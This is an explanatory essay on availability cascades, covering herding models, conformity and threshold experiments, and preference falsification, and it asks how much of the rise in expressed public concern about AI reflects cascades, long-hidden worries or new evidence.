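# Availability Cascades: How Public Fear of a Risk Feeds on Itself, and Whether Concern About AI Does

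## What an availability cascade is

Most people cannot check for themselves whether a waste dump, a pesticide or an AI system is dangerous, so they judge by what they hear from neighbours, reporters and officials. An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which people voice alarm about a danger, the alarm makes the danger easier to call to mind and so more believable, and more people then voice alarm. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) to explain why Americans had demanded costly action against dangers that Kuran and Sunstein thought were small.

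### Judging by what comes to mind

The word "availability" comes from psychology. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often estimate how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this rule of thumb the availability heuristic. For instance, someone may estimate the divorce rate in their town by recalling divorces among their acquaintances. The heuristic usually works because common things are easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

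In one study, Tversky and Kahneman played people a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. Others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Some listeners then wrote down every name they could remember. On average they recalled about twelve of the very famous people but only about eight of the others. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list held more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly picked the sex with the famous names.

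Some later experiments with famous names have found a smaller effect. A companion study seems more reliable. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place. According to FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, a 2016 project called Many Labs 3 repeated the task with about 2,900 participants and found the same bias, with an effect size of half a standard deviation.

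Psychologists still dispute whether people judge how common something is by how easy it feels to recall examples. In the usual test, researchers ask some people for a few examples and others for many, which is harder. If the feeling of ease drives judgment, the people asked for a few should rate the thing as more common, even though they produced fewer examples. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a blog post, concludes that this effect has no empirical support and cites the only replication registered in advance. The theory of cascades probably doesn't depend on the effect. It requires people to give more weight to dangers they have heard more about, which they could do because they remember more examples, regardless of how easy recall feels.

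People can badly misjudge real dangers. *Availability*, an essay on the heuristic from Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues whose subjects thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, and that homicide was more common than suicide. Disease killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. An obvious explanation is that people talk about murders more than suicides, although the mistaken estimates alone cannot show that.

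Remembering examples is of little use for judging how likely an event is when it has no real precedent. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people instead try to imagine a story that leads to the event, and think the event likely if a story comes to mind easily or if one is especially compelling. They expected that many readers had found an accidental nuclear war more probable after seeing one in a film. A lack of vivid stories can also make people too calm. They quoted a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates, in which people on flood plains seemed to treat the worst flood they had recently lived through as the worst they needed to worry about.

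### How talk and judgment feed each other

Experimenters who study risk judgment typically have subjects answer alone, control what they hear, and stop them from talking to each other. Kuran and Sunstein thought this left out the most important factor, that in ordinary life people get their examples of a risk from one another. They defined an availability cascade as a self-reinforcing process by which a group forms a belief: someone expresses a perception, others respond, and the perception gains "increasing plausibility through its rising availability in public discourse".

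Suppose a local paper reports that families near an old dump are worried. Readers now find it easier to think of the dump as a hazard, and they rate the risk higher. Some of them speak at a meeting or warn a neighbour, so the next person who wonders about the dump has heard more alarming things than the first readers had. That person has probably also heard fewer reassuring things, because residents who doubt the danger meet fewer people who agree with them and start to keep quiet.

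"Availability cascade" is Kuran and Sunstein's name for a combination of two processes. In an informational cascade, people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it and might know better. In a reputational cascade, people voice a belief to win approval or avoid blame, whether or not they believe it. Kuran and Sunstein expected the two to usually occur together.

Because of the second motive, they distinguish a private risk judgment, which is what a person thinks about a danger, from a public risk judgment, which is what that person tells others. An official who studies the reports on a waste dump may decide that it is harmless but still tell residents he is deeply concerned, because he expects calm to look callous. Public talk can therefore grow more alarmed while private opinion stays the same. Worry can also grow among people who think it unwise to mention it. The gap between private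 and public judgments may close, since people who hear only alarm, some of it feigned, may come to believe it. Anonymous polls reveal private judgments better than speeches or petitions do.

Busy people who take mental shortcuts will make mistakes about risk even without social influence. Kuran and Sunstein argued that shortcuts do not explain why millions of people would make the same mistake, and they inferred that people had formed their views in response to each other. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a single television programme could mislead millions of viewers in the same way without any of them influencing another.

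If people do depend on each other in this way, the same facts can lead to very different public opinion, depending on whether a cascade starts and which one. Opinion can also swing suddenly without much new evidence. Kuran and Sunstein pointed to nuclear power, which the French widely accepted in 1999 while many Americans feared it. This contrast fits the theory, but it does not establish that a cascade took place in either country, because France and the United States differ in many other ways.

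### What counts as a cascade

On Kuran and Sunstein's account, an availability cascade occurs when some people's alarm frightens others, whose reactions frighten still more. They thought this had happened quickly after the crash of TWA Flight 800 in 1996. If millions of people saw news of a crash and each concluded, perhaps through the availability heuristic, that flying is dangerous, that would not be a cascade, even if their alarm led to a new law, because they would not be reacting to one another.

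An availability cascade takes time and needs people who differ in how easily they are alarmed. If everyone were equally fearful, they would all react at once to the first news. In a cascade, the most easily alarmed people react first, and their alarm spreads to people who would have ignored the original report. Fear stops spreading, though, when people differ so much that they consider each other's opinions irrelevant. This is one reason some cascades stay within one town, political party or profession.

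Timing alone is a weak clue, though. People may hear the news on different days, or take a month to read a report, and then become alarmed independently. The question is whether the later ones would have become alarmed without the earlier ones, and that is rarely easy to find out.

The definition covers true beliefs as well as false ones, so the theory doesn't justify using "cascade" as a polite word for panic. Kuran and Sunstein have a separate term, availability error, for a mistaken belief that comes from relying on the heuristic. They count the struggle for black civil rights and the fall of communism among the social changes that involved striking cascades, and they credit campaigners with drawing attention to problems that the public had long neglected. Still, they thought the public had overreacted in all three of their main cases (the Love Canal waste dump, the apple spray Alar and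 TWA 800), and they devote much of the article to ways of shielding governments from that kind of pressure.

The same process can also make people less worried about a risk. People across a country may believe that their environment is clean because everyone else seems to believe it, and anyone who raises the alarm then looks foolish. Kuran and Sunstein wrote much less about this possibility than about scares, but they thought it could hide very serious dangers and cause large numbers of deaths.

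It can be rational to join a cascade. Someone who knows little about a danger benefits from paying attention to what others appear to know, and wanting a good reputation is normal; Kuran and Sunstein call indifference to it a mark of sociopathy. The availability heuristic is the only part of their theory that departs from the economist's standard picture of a rational actor, and even the heuristic may be the best choice for a person with little time to investigate. But when most people make the sensible choice to rely on each other's opinions, they can reach a confident consensus based on very little evidence.

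### Where the theory came from

Kuran and Sunstein built their theory largely from existing ideas. They took the psychology from Tversky and Kahneman, and the informational part from models of herding that economists had published in the early 1990s, in which people reasonably copy those who chose before them. The theory as a whole also drew on older work by social scientists such as Thomas Schelling and Mark Granovetter, including Granovetter's 1978 models of how one person's decision to act depends on how many others have already acted.

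The reputational half owed most to Kuran, who had spent a decade studying political opinions that people hide. In papers published in 1989 and 1991, he argued that revolutions surprise almost everyone because many people have concealed their opposition, so a small disturbance can bring it into the open very fast. The second paper was about the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) extended the argument to how public talk changes private thought.

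Legal scholars had paid little attention to either kind of cascade. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) was new in linking the two through the availability heuristic and applying the result to the regulation of risk. It reached readers outside the law reviews when an abridged version appeared in Sunstein's book *Risk and Reason* (2002).

Kuran first used reputational cascades to explain how opinions that people already held came into the open. He and Sunstein later used them to explain how poorly founded fears spread. Anyone applying the theory may find these processes hard to tell apart, because in both cases many people suddenly start saying something that few had said in public before.

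### The question about AI

Public argument about AI raised this difficulty in September 2026. On 18 September, Sharp (2026) wrote in *Some of All Fears* that anxiety about AI was rational but that the previous ten days of conversation had been absurd and irresponsible. These views are consistent, since a fear can be well founded while the talk about it runs out of control.

Five days earlier, *The contagion of fear* (2026), a post on the computing blog The Observation Deck, told a story from the author's student days. The author and some friends walked into a packed computer lab, announced in mock alarm that a virus was spreading, and told everyone to eject their floppy disks. People switched off their machines, tore out cables, screamed and ran from the room. There was no virus, but the students had no quick way to check, and ejecting a disk took little effort. They might well have behaved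 the same way if the virus had been real, so an onlooker could not have told from the panic whether there was one.

Expressed concern about AI, meaning the worry people show in posts, speeches, letters and poll answers, rose between 2023 and 2026. How much of that rise came from people reacting to each other's alarm, how much from worries they had long kept to themselves, and how much from new evidence that would have alarmed them anyway?

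## How people learn alarm from each other

Kuran and Sunstein used five imaginary people to show how an informational cascade works. Ames says a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has major doubts but drops them because of Ames. Cotton would have called the idea silly, but takes it seriously after hearing that Ames and Barr both believe it. Douglas sees three alarmed people and agrees without further thought. Entin finds that all his friends agree and decides they can't be wrong.

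All five now believe the dump is dangerous, although perhaps only Ames ever had any evidence. None of them is trying to please the others.

### The herding model

Kuran and Sunstein drew on herding models that show when this kind of copying makes sense and how often it goes wrong. The standard model comes from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) independently reached much the same result. In both models, people decide one after another. Each person has some private evidence and sees what earlier people chose, but not why.

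The model can describe a toxic spill. Suppose a town's water is equally likely at the outset to be dangerous or safe. Each resident privately comes across one clue, such as an odd taste or a remark by someone who works at the plant. Each clue points to the truth with probability p, which is more than one half, and one person's clue has no influence on another's. Residents then take turns saying "dangerous" or "safe", and they care only about being right.

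Ames speaks first and can only follow his own clue, so Barr can work out what that clue was. If Barr's clue agrees with it, Barr repeats Ames's verdict. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and Barr flips a coin.

Cotton speaks third. If Ames and Barr disagreed, Cotton can tell that their clues pointed in opposite directions, so Cotton ignores both and relies on a single private clue, as Ames did. If both said "dangerous", Cotton knows that Ames had an alarming clue and that Barr probably did too, although Barr may have had a reassuring one and flipped a coin. Together, these outweigh Cotton's own clue, so Cotton says "dangerous" even if that clue was reassuring.

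Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch call this an informational cascade, a situation in which a person's best choice no longer depends on their own evidence. Douglas learns nothing from Cotton's verdict, because Cotton would have given the same one whatever Cotton's own evidence showed. Douglas therefore faces the same decision as Cotton and makes the same choice, and so does Entin. Even if a thousand more residents follow, the town has no more evidence than it had after Barr spoke.

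### What happens when clues are right 70% of the time

Suppose the water really is dangerous and p is 0.7. The clues of Ames and Barr can fall out in four ways.

| Ames's clue | Barr's clue | Probability | What they say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Danger | 0.49 | Both say "dangerous" |
| Danger | Safe | 0.21 | Barr's coin decides: both say "dangerous" (0.105) or they split (0.105) |
| Safe | Danger | 0.21 | Barr's coin decides: both say "safe" (0.105) or they split (0.105) |
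| Safe | Safe | 0.09 | Both say "safe" |

The probability that a correct cascade has begun after two people is therefore 0.49 + 0.105 = 0.595, or p(p+1)/2 in general. The probability that a wrong cascade has begun is 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195, or (1−p)(2−p)/2. In the remaining 21% of cases, Ames and Barr disagree, and the next two people start afresh.

With the same figures, two alarmed verdicts in a row have probability 0.595 if the water is dangerous and 0.195 if it is safe. Hearing them should raise Cotton's estimate of the danger from 50% to about 75%. Cotton's own reassuring clue lowers it only to 57%, so Cotton gives way. If each clue is right with probability p, the odds of danger after two alarmed verdicts and a reassuring clue are (1+p) to (2−p), which favour danger whenever clues are better than guesswork.

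Since a split only postpones the outcome, a cascade almost certainly starts sooner or later. With p at 0.7, the chance that none has begun after ten people is about 1 in 2,500. The long-run chance of a wrong cascade is its share of the two possible endings, 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 0.25. The general formula is

(1−p)(2−p) / (2(1−p+p²)).

Copying is worthwhile for a resident who speaks late, because it raises their chance of being right from 70%, if they ignored everyone else, to 75%. But if residents could see all of each other's clues, a large town would almost certainly find the truth. Nearly all of that benefit is lost because everyone from the start of the cascade onward unintentionally keeps their evidence to themselves.

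The order in which clues happen to arrive can also determine what people conclude. If the first four clues are danger, danger, safe, safe, the whole town ends up alarmed, whereas the opposite order leaves it calm. In Banerjee's best-known illustration, which is more extreme, a hundred people choose between two restaurants, all initially thinking that restaurant A is very slightly more likely to be the better one. Ninety-nine then get a private hint in favour of B, and one gets a hint in favour of A. If that one person chooses first, the second person's hint cancels the first person's, so the second person follows the slight initial preference and chooses A. The third person can learn nothing from the second's choice and reasons the same way, as does everyone after them, so all hundred eat at A.

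A better-informed first speaker can make a group less accurate. Suppose everyone knows that Ames's clue is right 71% of the time, against 70% for everyone else's. Barr now has reason to follow Ames even when Barr's own clue points the other way, and so does everyone after Barr. The town ends up right 71% of the time. It would have been right 75% of the time if Ames's clue had been no more reliable than the others. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of this research, mentions an old remedy. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that the junior ones could not simply follow their elders.

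Residents choose when to speak. The survey describes a 1997 model by Zhang in which people choose when to act, and those with better information have less reason to wait. Everyone holds back until the best-informed person moves, and then the others follow at once. Sudden agreement can therefore come from one person's evidence, as well as from a report that everyone has read.

### Why such a belief is fragile

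In the model, public confidence stops growing once a cascade starts. If each person's clue is right 70% of the time and the first two people both call the water dangerous, their verdicts justify 75% confidence that it is, and the next ten thousand verdicts add nothing. A sensible resident knows this, so new evidence could easily change their mind.

Suppose the health department now announces that a test, no more reliable than one resident's clue, points to safety. The next resident with a reassuring clue has two pieces of evidence for safety against one or two for danger, and will say "safe". Even a test that is right only 58% of the time would make residents consult their own clues again. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that public evidence weaker than a single person's private evidence can break a cascade that millions have joined.

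They also calculated how much occasional public evidence helps. If clues are right 75% of the time and no public evidence appears, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. That chance rises to 86% if one piece of public evidence appears on average along the way, and to 98% if ten do.

Early public evidence helps less reliably, because it may set off the cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues gave the example of oat bran, which became popular when early medical reports suggested that it lowered cholesterol. The fad died after a new study contradicted those reports, but another study then found that oat bran was moderately effective.

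They also cited a New Mexico village where 84 growers could plant a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. None planted it in 1945, 60% did in 1947, and only 3% did in 1949, after the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. The reversal fits cascade theory, which predicts fast reversals, but does not prove it. The same thing would have happened if each grower had planted the corn, eaten it and disliked it.

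In the simple model, alarm is fragile, so if it persists even though people have heard and trust good contrary evidence, the model cannot be the whole explanation. Something else must be sustaining the alarm, such as fear of disapproval, which tends to grow as more people join.

### Do people behave this way in the laboratory?

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the classic test in 1997. They used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark ball, the other with two dark and one light. They secretly chose an urn, and six participants took turns drawing a ball from it in private, putting it back, and announcing which urn they thought it was. A correct guess earned two dollars. A ball's color pointed to the right urn two times in three, and participants heard the earlier guesses but didn't see the earlier balls. In 56 rounds of the basic version, early guesses leaned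 far enough one way to make a cascade possible, and one formed in 41 of those rounds.

Other experimenters wondered whether participants were doing the reasoning. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran their own test and found little sign of it. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their participants' choices much better. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the original experiment, added a version that rewarded people for agreeing with the group, and did observe substantial cascades.

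The largest body of evidence suggests that people copy too little. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this kind. In total, 2,813 people made 29,923 decisions, according to *The Wisdom Of Others*, a post about the study on the blog Overcoming Bias. When the evidence favoured following others over their own clue, most participants wrongly stuck with their clue. The average participant followed others only when their own clue was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right, but should have done so whenever it was more likely wrong than right. Weizsäcker reported that participants in these situations earned 53% of what they could have, barely better than choosing at random.

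Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected to Weizsäcker's method. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the clues from the data, even though the experimenters had told participants the true figures, and this could make sensible participants look irrational. The objection concerns how irrational participants were and doesn't suggest that they copied each other blindly.

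This kind of stubbornness costs the stubborn person money but helps those who come later. If everyone in Barr's position followed their own clue instead of flipping a coin, two matching verdicts would mean two matching clues. With p at 0.7, the long-run chance of a correct cascade would then rise from 75% to 84%.

Copying others can also help people make better choices. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues gave two groups the same public data but showed only one group what others had chosen. Those choices added no information, yet the group that saw them picked the best option more often. Presumably some people had read the data better than others, and the rest benefited from imitating them.

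These experiments don't show that towns are safe from cascades, because every participant has a private clue, the ball, and knows exactly how reliable it is. Kuran and Sunstein thought that an erroneous cascade mainly requires most people to have little reliable information of their own. This is usually true after a chemical spill, and a resident with no information has no evidence to weigh against other people's alarm.

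### Reasons, strong evidence and shades of opinion

The simple model leaves out things that often help real groups avoid or correct mistakes, such as conversation. Ames can say that the water tasted of solvent, and Barr can reply that it always has. If everybody passed on everything they knew, the evidence would accumulate and the town would eventually get the right answer.

In their 2021 survey, though, Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people often give a reason or two of their own and leave out the reasons they heard from others. They extended the model so that each person also learns the clue of the person just before them, and wrong cascades still formed and could last forever. Wrong cascades also survive if finding out someone's reasons takes even a little effort, because at some point copying becomes easier.

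Strong private evidence can also break a cascade. An engineer who knows what was in the leaking tank doesn't need to defer to a hundred neighbours. Smith and Sørensen showed in 2000 that a crowd like the one in the model is sure to learn the truth if and only if there is no limit to how strong one person's evidence can be. Without a limit, someone eventually has evidence that outweighs everything before it.

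People may recognise someone who is better informed by their dissent. If two tourists choose a restaurant and a third person walks past it, the third may well be a local who knows the food. Anyone who sees this has reason to follow the third person instead of the tourists.

This correction can take a very long time, since overwhelming evidence may be extremely rare. It also depends on people looking for evidence. In the simplest version of the model with a small charge for each clue, only Ames buys one. A clue that contradicted Ames's choice would at best return Barr to even odds, so Barr saves the money and copies Ames, and everyone else copies too. In the case of a spill, the charge corresponds to the time it takes to read the reports.

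The third omission is degrees of worry. If residents could state any probability from 0 to 100%, each answer would reflect the speaker's own clue as well as the earlier answers, so later listeners could work out the clue and no cascade would start. A choice of only a few grades helps less and can make things worse. Suppose residents may also say "can't tell", and the penalty for an error is the square of its size. Ames, whose clue is right 70% of the time, expects a penalty of 0.30 if he follows it. "Can't tell" is always off by 0.5, for a penalty of 0.25, so he says that whatever his clue. Nobody learns anything from his answer, so the rest of the town repeats it. With five grades instead of three, the typical long-run error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2.

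People often express concern publicly through yes-or-no acts, such as signing a letter or sharing a post, so anyone who counts signatures or shares learns less than they would from hearing each person's estimate of the risk.

### Counting copies as evidence

Everyone in the 1992 model knows who is copying and discounts them accordingly. Real people often fail to do this, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. If three neighbours are worried because of the same newspaper article, a fourth may treat each neighbour's worry as a separate reason to worry.

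Someone who treats every verdict as independent can greatly overestimate the odds of danger. Suppose ten residents in a row have said "dangerous", with clues right 70% of the time. Only the first two verdicts carry any evidence, and they justify odds of about 3 to 1. Someone who took all ten as independent judgments would multiply ten odds of 7 to 3 together and get nearly 4,800 to 1.

The 2021 survey describes two models of people who make this mistake. In Eyster and Rabin's model, everyone assumes that all earlier speakers relied only on their own evidence. Later speakers therefore count the first few opinions many times over, and can become very confident of something false. This can happen even when people can express exactly how strongly they hold an opinion, which would prevent an ordinary cascade.

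Bohren considered milder errors. In that model, some people make up their minds alone, and the others have a rough idea of how many do. If their estimate is accurate enough, the independent minority keeps correcting the crowd, which ends up right. If they greatly underestimate copying, they can become certain of the wrong answer. If they greatly overestimate it, they treat almost all agreement as imitation and never settle on an answer, so dismissing a widespread opinion as herding without checking is also a mistake. These results describe what would follow from such errors, not how often people make them.

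Entin seems to make a mistake when he concludes that his friends cannot all be wrong, since Barr, Cotton and Douglas had all relied on Ames or on each other. In the strict model, a fifth resident would see that the later verdicts added no information.

Kuran and Sunstein describe informational cascades in two ways that are in tension. They wrote that a claim seems more valid as the number of apparent believers grows, until people's doubts weaken or disappear. They also wrote that the resulting belief can be fragile because it rests on little information. In the 1992 model, beliefs are fragile because confidence stops growing after the first few speakers. If people instead become more certain with each new believer, modest contrary evidence will not change their minds, and a mistaken alarm or a mistaken calm could last much longer than it would in the model.

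Kuran and Sunstein suggested that when one person repeats a judgment, listeners may respond much as if a second person had endorsed it. They cited a 1977 experiment in which the psychologists Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students three times, at two-week intervals, how confident they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true. Twenty of the statements appeared every time. Average ratings for these repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, for false statements as well as true ones. Ratings for the other statements did not rise in this way. Kuran and Sunstein also cited an experiment Schwartz published in 1982 as confirmation.

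Half a point on a seven-point scale is a modest change, and the students had little reason to care about the statements. Someone deciding whether to move house may be harder to sway. But residents of a frightened town hear the same claim far more than three times, often from people who heard it from each other.

Listeners also consider who is speaking. Kuran and Sunstein imagined a hundred people denying that a waste site is dangerous, joined by a spokesperson for chemical manufacturers who releases data to support them. Most listeners would discount the data because the industry has so much at stake, and some might suspect a cover-up and become more worried. People distrust different sources, which is another reason a cascade may stay within one group.

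## How reputation changes what people say

In the herding model, everyone says what they think. A resident speaking at a real meeting about a toxic spill may also wonder how the neighbours will react, and reputational cascades arise from that concern.

Kuran and Sunstein imagined a spill after which reporters hoping to make their names and politicians who want a green record start attacking the company responsible. The first people to notice join in to look virtuous. As the criticism gets louder, more people realise what others now expect of them, and they join in too. The process stops when the news has reached everyone who cares enough about their reputation. By then the whole town may be denouncing the company, although nobody has changed their mind about the spill.

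### Preference and knowledge falsification

Kuran's earlier work supplied two terms for the gap between what people think and what they say. Preference falsification means publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference. Knowledge falsification means publicly misstating what one believes or knows, such as how large a risk is. An official who endorses a frightening report despite knowing of data that undermine it is falsifying knowledge. An official who praises a plan to relocate the residents while privately thinking it ludicrous is falsifying a preference. Kuran and Sunstein believed that officials at Love Canal had done both.

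The terms don't imply blame. Someone who knows nothing about a subject and goes along with a roomful of experts for fear of looking foolish is also falsifying, and the meeting probably goes better as a result.

Most falsification is milder than an outright lie. People keep a doubt to themselves, sound keener on a policy than they are, or describe mild concern as intense fear. They may also say different things to different audiences. Kuran and Sunstein imagined a graduate student who plays down a spill to sceptical advisers and then exaggerates it to reporters looking for an incompetent scientist to expose, so that neither audience learns what the student thinks.

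### Approval, blame and insurance

Kuran and Sunstein described approval as a subsidy on saying certain things and disapproval as a tax on saying others. Some people can reward or punish speech more than others can. A senior official, for example, has more favours to grant or refuse than a clerk. Intensity matters as well as numbers, so five people who call it a horrible crime to throw away aluminium cans may exert more pressure than fifty who mildly favour recycling.

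People can also earn approval by punishing someone else. In one of the article's examples, a New Yorker knows there is little alarming evidence about a site, but hints that an official who urges calm should lose their job for being weak on the environment. People can therefore help enforce an alarm they don't share.

Doubters also have to explain themselves. When almost everyone calls a place deadly, people can agree that there is an emergency without giving reasons, but anyone who advises doing nothing must justify that at length. Some doubters keep quiet, or even join in, to be left alone. This could silence people who don't much mind being disliked but have other things to do.

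People may change what they say because they expect pressure, even if no one has threatened or bribed them. An official who thinks a spill is harmless may still express some concern, in case the public later decides it was dangerous. Kuran and Sunstein call this buying reputational insurance. By hedging, the official gives up the chance to be known as one of the first to get the spill right. A scientist who fears ridicule could do the opposite and understate a danger.

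Reputation can push people away from the majority view as well as towards it. Kuran and Sunstein described a town where most people seem alarmed but a prominent newspaper columnist says the worries are unjustified. One resident comes to share the alarm because so many others do. Another shares it but pretends to be calm because the columnist could damage her career. Her silence slows the cascade, and the town may end up dismissing a grave risk. Some people also enjoy general disapproval, especially if a group of dissidents admires them for it.

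### Asch's lines

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the classic test of how far people will go to agree with a group. Seven to nine male college students sat in a room and called out, one after another, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch, and people who do the task alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. All but one of the students were working for Asch. In 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer, and the real subject, who sat near the end, answered after hearing most of them.

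The 123 subjects went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter never gave in, and some gave in nearly every time.

Asch then varied the size of the majority. One opponent caused errors in 3.6% of answers, two in 13.6% and three in 31.8%. Adding more opponents, up to fifteen, made little difference.

When one other person in the room gave correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group. In some sessions the dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's, and subjects' errors still fell to 9%. When an ally joined the majority after six rounds, subjects began to give in about as often as those who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally instead left the room, supposedly to see the dean.

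Kuran and Sunstein cited Asch's work but exaggerated how much one dissenter reduces conformity. They wrote that a single dissenter cut the error rate to less than 1%, but in Asch's article that is the rate for people judging alone. With a dissenter present, the error rate fell from 36.8% to about 9%, so some people still gave in to the majority.

Asch's subjects conformed for different reasons, not only to fit in. In interviews afterwards, some said they had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right, which is the informational motive. Others suspected that the majority was copying the first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway. Some thought the disagreement revealed a defect in themselves that they had to hide. So even in a laboratory, with the right answer in plain view, some people who publicly gave the same wrong answer believed it and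 others did not.

The finding has held up fairly well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 participants and five confederates per group. They found an error rate of 33%, and 25% among participants who earned money for correct answers. They also cite an analysis of 44 close replications, mostly with male American students, that found an average error rate of 25%. When they asked political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power in Switzerland, 38% of answers conformed to the group's. People asked about a waste dump can't check their answer by looking at lines on a card, as Asch's students could, so they may be easier to sway, though they may also care more about the answer.

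### Thresholds

Asch's subjects faced a fixed majority, but in a cascade the majority grows as people join it. The outcome depends on how many others each person needs to see join first. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this number or share a person's threshold. For someone deciding whether to voice a worry, the threshold is the share of others who must speak up first.

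Granovetter's example was a riot. A hundred people are standing in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second. Granovetter suggested that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker. Yet 99 of the 100 people are the same, so it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

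F(S) is the share of people whose threshold is S or lower. If a share S is already taking part, the share taking part a moment later is F(S), and the crowd stops growing when F(S) equals S. A small gap in the range of thresholds can stop that growth very early.

A person's threshold reflects everything they stand to gain or lose by joining, so two people can have the same threshold for different reasons. Granovetter noted that they may also have different politics.

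### A worked illustration

A small model shows what this means for public alarm. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are made up. Suppose that a person voices alarm whenever

b + a + r(2S − 1) > 0.

Here b is the person's private alarm, which is negative if they are unworried, and a is pressure from campaigners to sound alarmed. S is the share of public voices that are alarmed, and r is how much the person cares about reputation. The term 2S − 1 is the alarmed share minus the calm share. It runs from −1, when every voice is calm, to +1, when every voice is alarmed. Solving for S gives the person's threshold:

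S* = ½(1 − (b + a)/r).

The person speaks once S is above S*.

| Person | b | a | r | Threshold S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, no pressure | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Unworried, under pressure | −0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Unworried, no pressure | −0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Worried, cares little about reputation | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | Below 0: always speaks |
| No view, no pressure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

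The worried person under no pressure and the unworried person under pressure both start voicing alarm once more than 35% of public voices are alarmed. The first had been hiding a real worry and the second is now feigning one, but a listener would hear the same words from both at the same time.

Even without campaigners or anyone else pressing them, an unworried person will feign alarm once more than 65% of voices are alarmed, because staying calm would then lose them too much approval. When fewer than 35% are alarmed, a worried person who cares about reputation keeps quiet, so public calm can be as misleading as public alarm.

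Whole towns can look alike in this way. Suppose all 100 residents of Norton are privately worried, with b running from 0.02 to 1.01 in steps of 0.01, and there are no campaigners. In Sutton, each resident's b is lower by 1.02, so nobody is worried, but campaigners put a pressure of a = 1.02 on everyone. Everybody in both towns has r = 1, and people count as calm until they voice alarm. Each Norton resident has a counterpart in Sutton with the same b + a, and therefore the same threshold. In both towns, the number of people voicing alarm rises from 1 to 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and then 100.

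An anonymous poll that people answered honestly would find 100 worried residents in Norton and none in Sutton. Counting speeches or signatures would not reveal the difference. If the most worried person in Norton had a b of 1.00 instead of 1.01, nobody there would speak, and a visitor would conclude that the town was content.

Public alarm can therefore rise suddenly because worried people stop hiding their worry or because unworried people start feigning it, and public statements alone do not show which. An AI researcher who kept quiet for years and then signed a warning could be in either group. New evidence could also be the cause, since it would raise b itself.

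The model leaves out the informational cascade, in which b changes as people listen to each other. Most real surges probably include some people of each kind, so it is useful to ask how many there are of each.

### Experiments that separate private from public

Researchers can sometimes find out whether reputation changes what people say by measuring the same view in private and in public. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin did this in 2018 with 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area (*From Extreme to Mainstream*, 2020). They told some participants that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in 2016 and others that Hillary Clinton had won the county. Both statements were true. They then offered everyone extra money to let the researchers donate to a strongly anti-immigration organisation on their behalf.

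Half the participants read that a website would report the results only as percentages. The other half read that it would show their individual decisions, and they also read a hint that the survey company knew their names.

Participants who had heard that Trump won were more likely to accept the donation in public than those who had heard that Clinton won (33% versus 20%), but about equally likely to accept it in private (31% versus 30%). Hearing that Trump won also raised participants' average guess of how many local voters held anti-immigrant views, from 43% to 50%. These results suggest that some people already held these views and became more willing to show them when they seemed more popular.

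The comparison alone doesn't show whether the news about Trump removed a stigma or the news about Clinton created one. An earlier experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues ran around the 2016 election suggests that the news about Trump removed a stigma.

In Pittsburgh there was no clear sign of feigning, since public donations did not significantly exceed private ones even when Trump seemed popular. Feigning would become more likely if a view seemed even more popular, and people seem to consider this possibility when they judge others. In a second experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues asked about 1,800 Democrats to split two dollars with someone who had agreed to the donation. They gave more to people who had donated publicly in an area where Trump had won than to people who had donated privately or in an area where Clinton had won. Presumably they thought that a public donor in an area Trump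 had won might have been going along with the neighbours.

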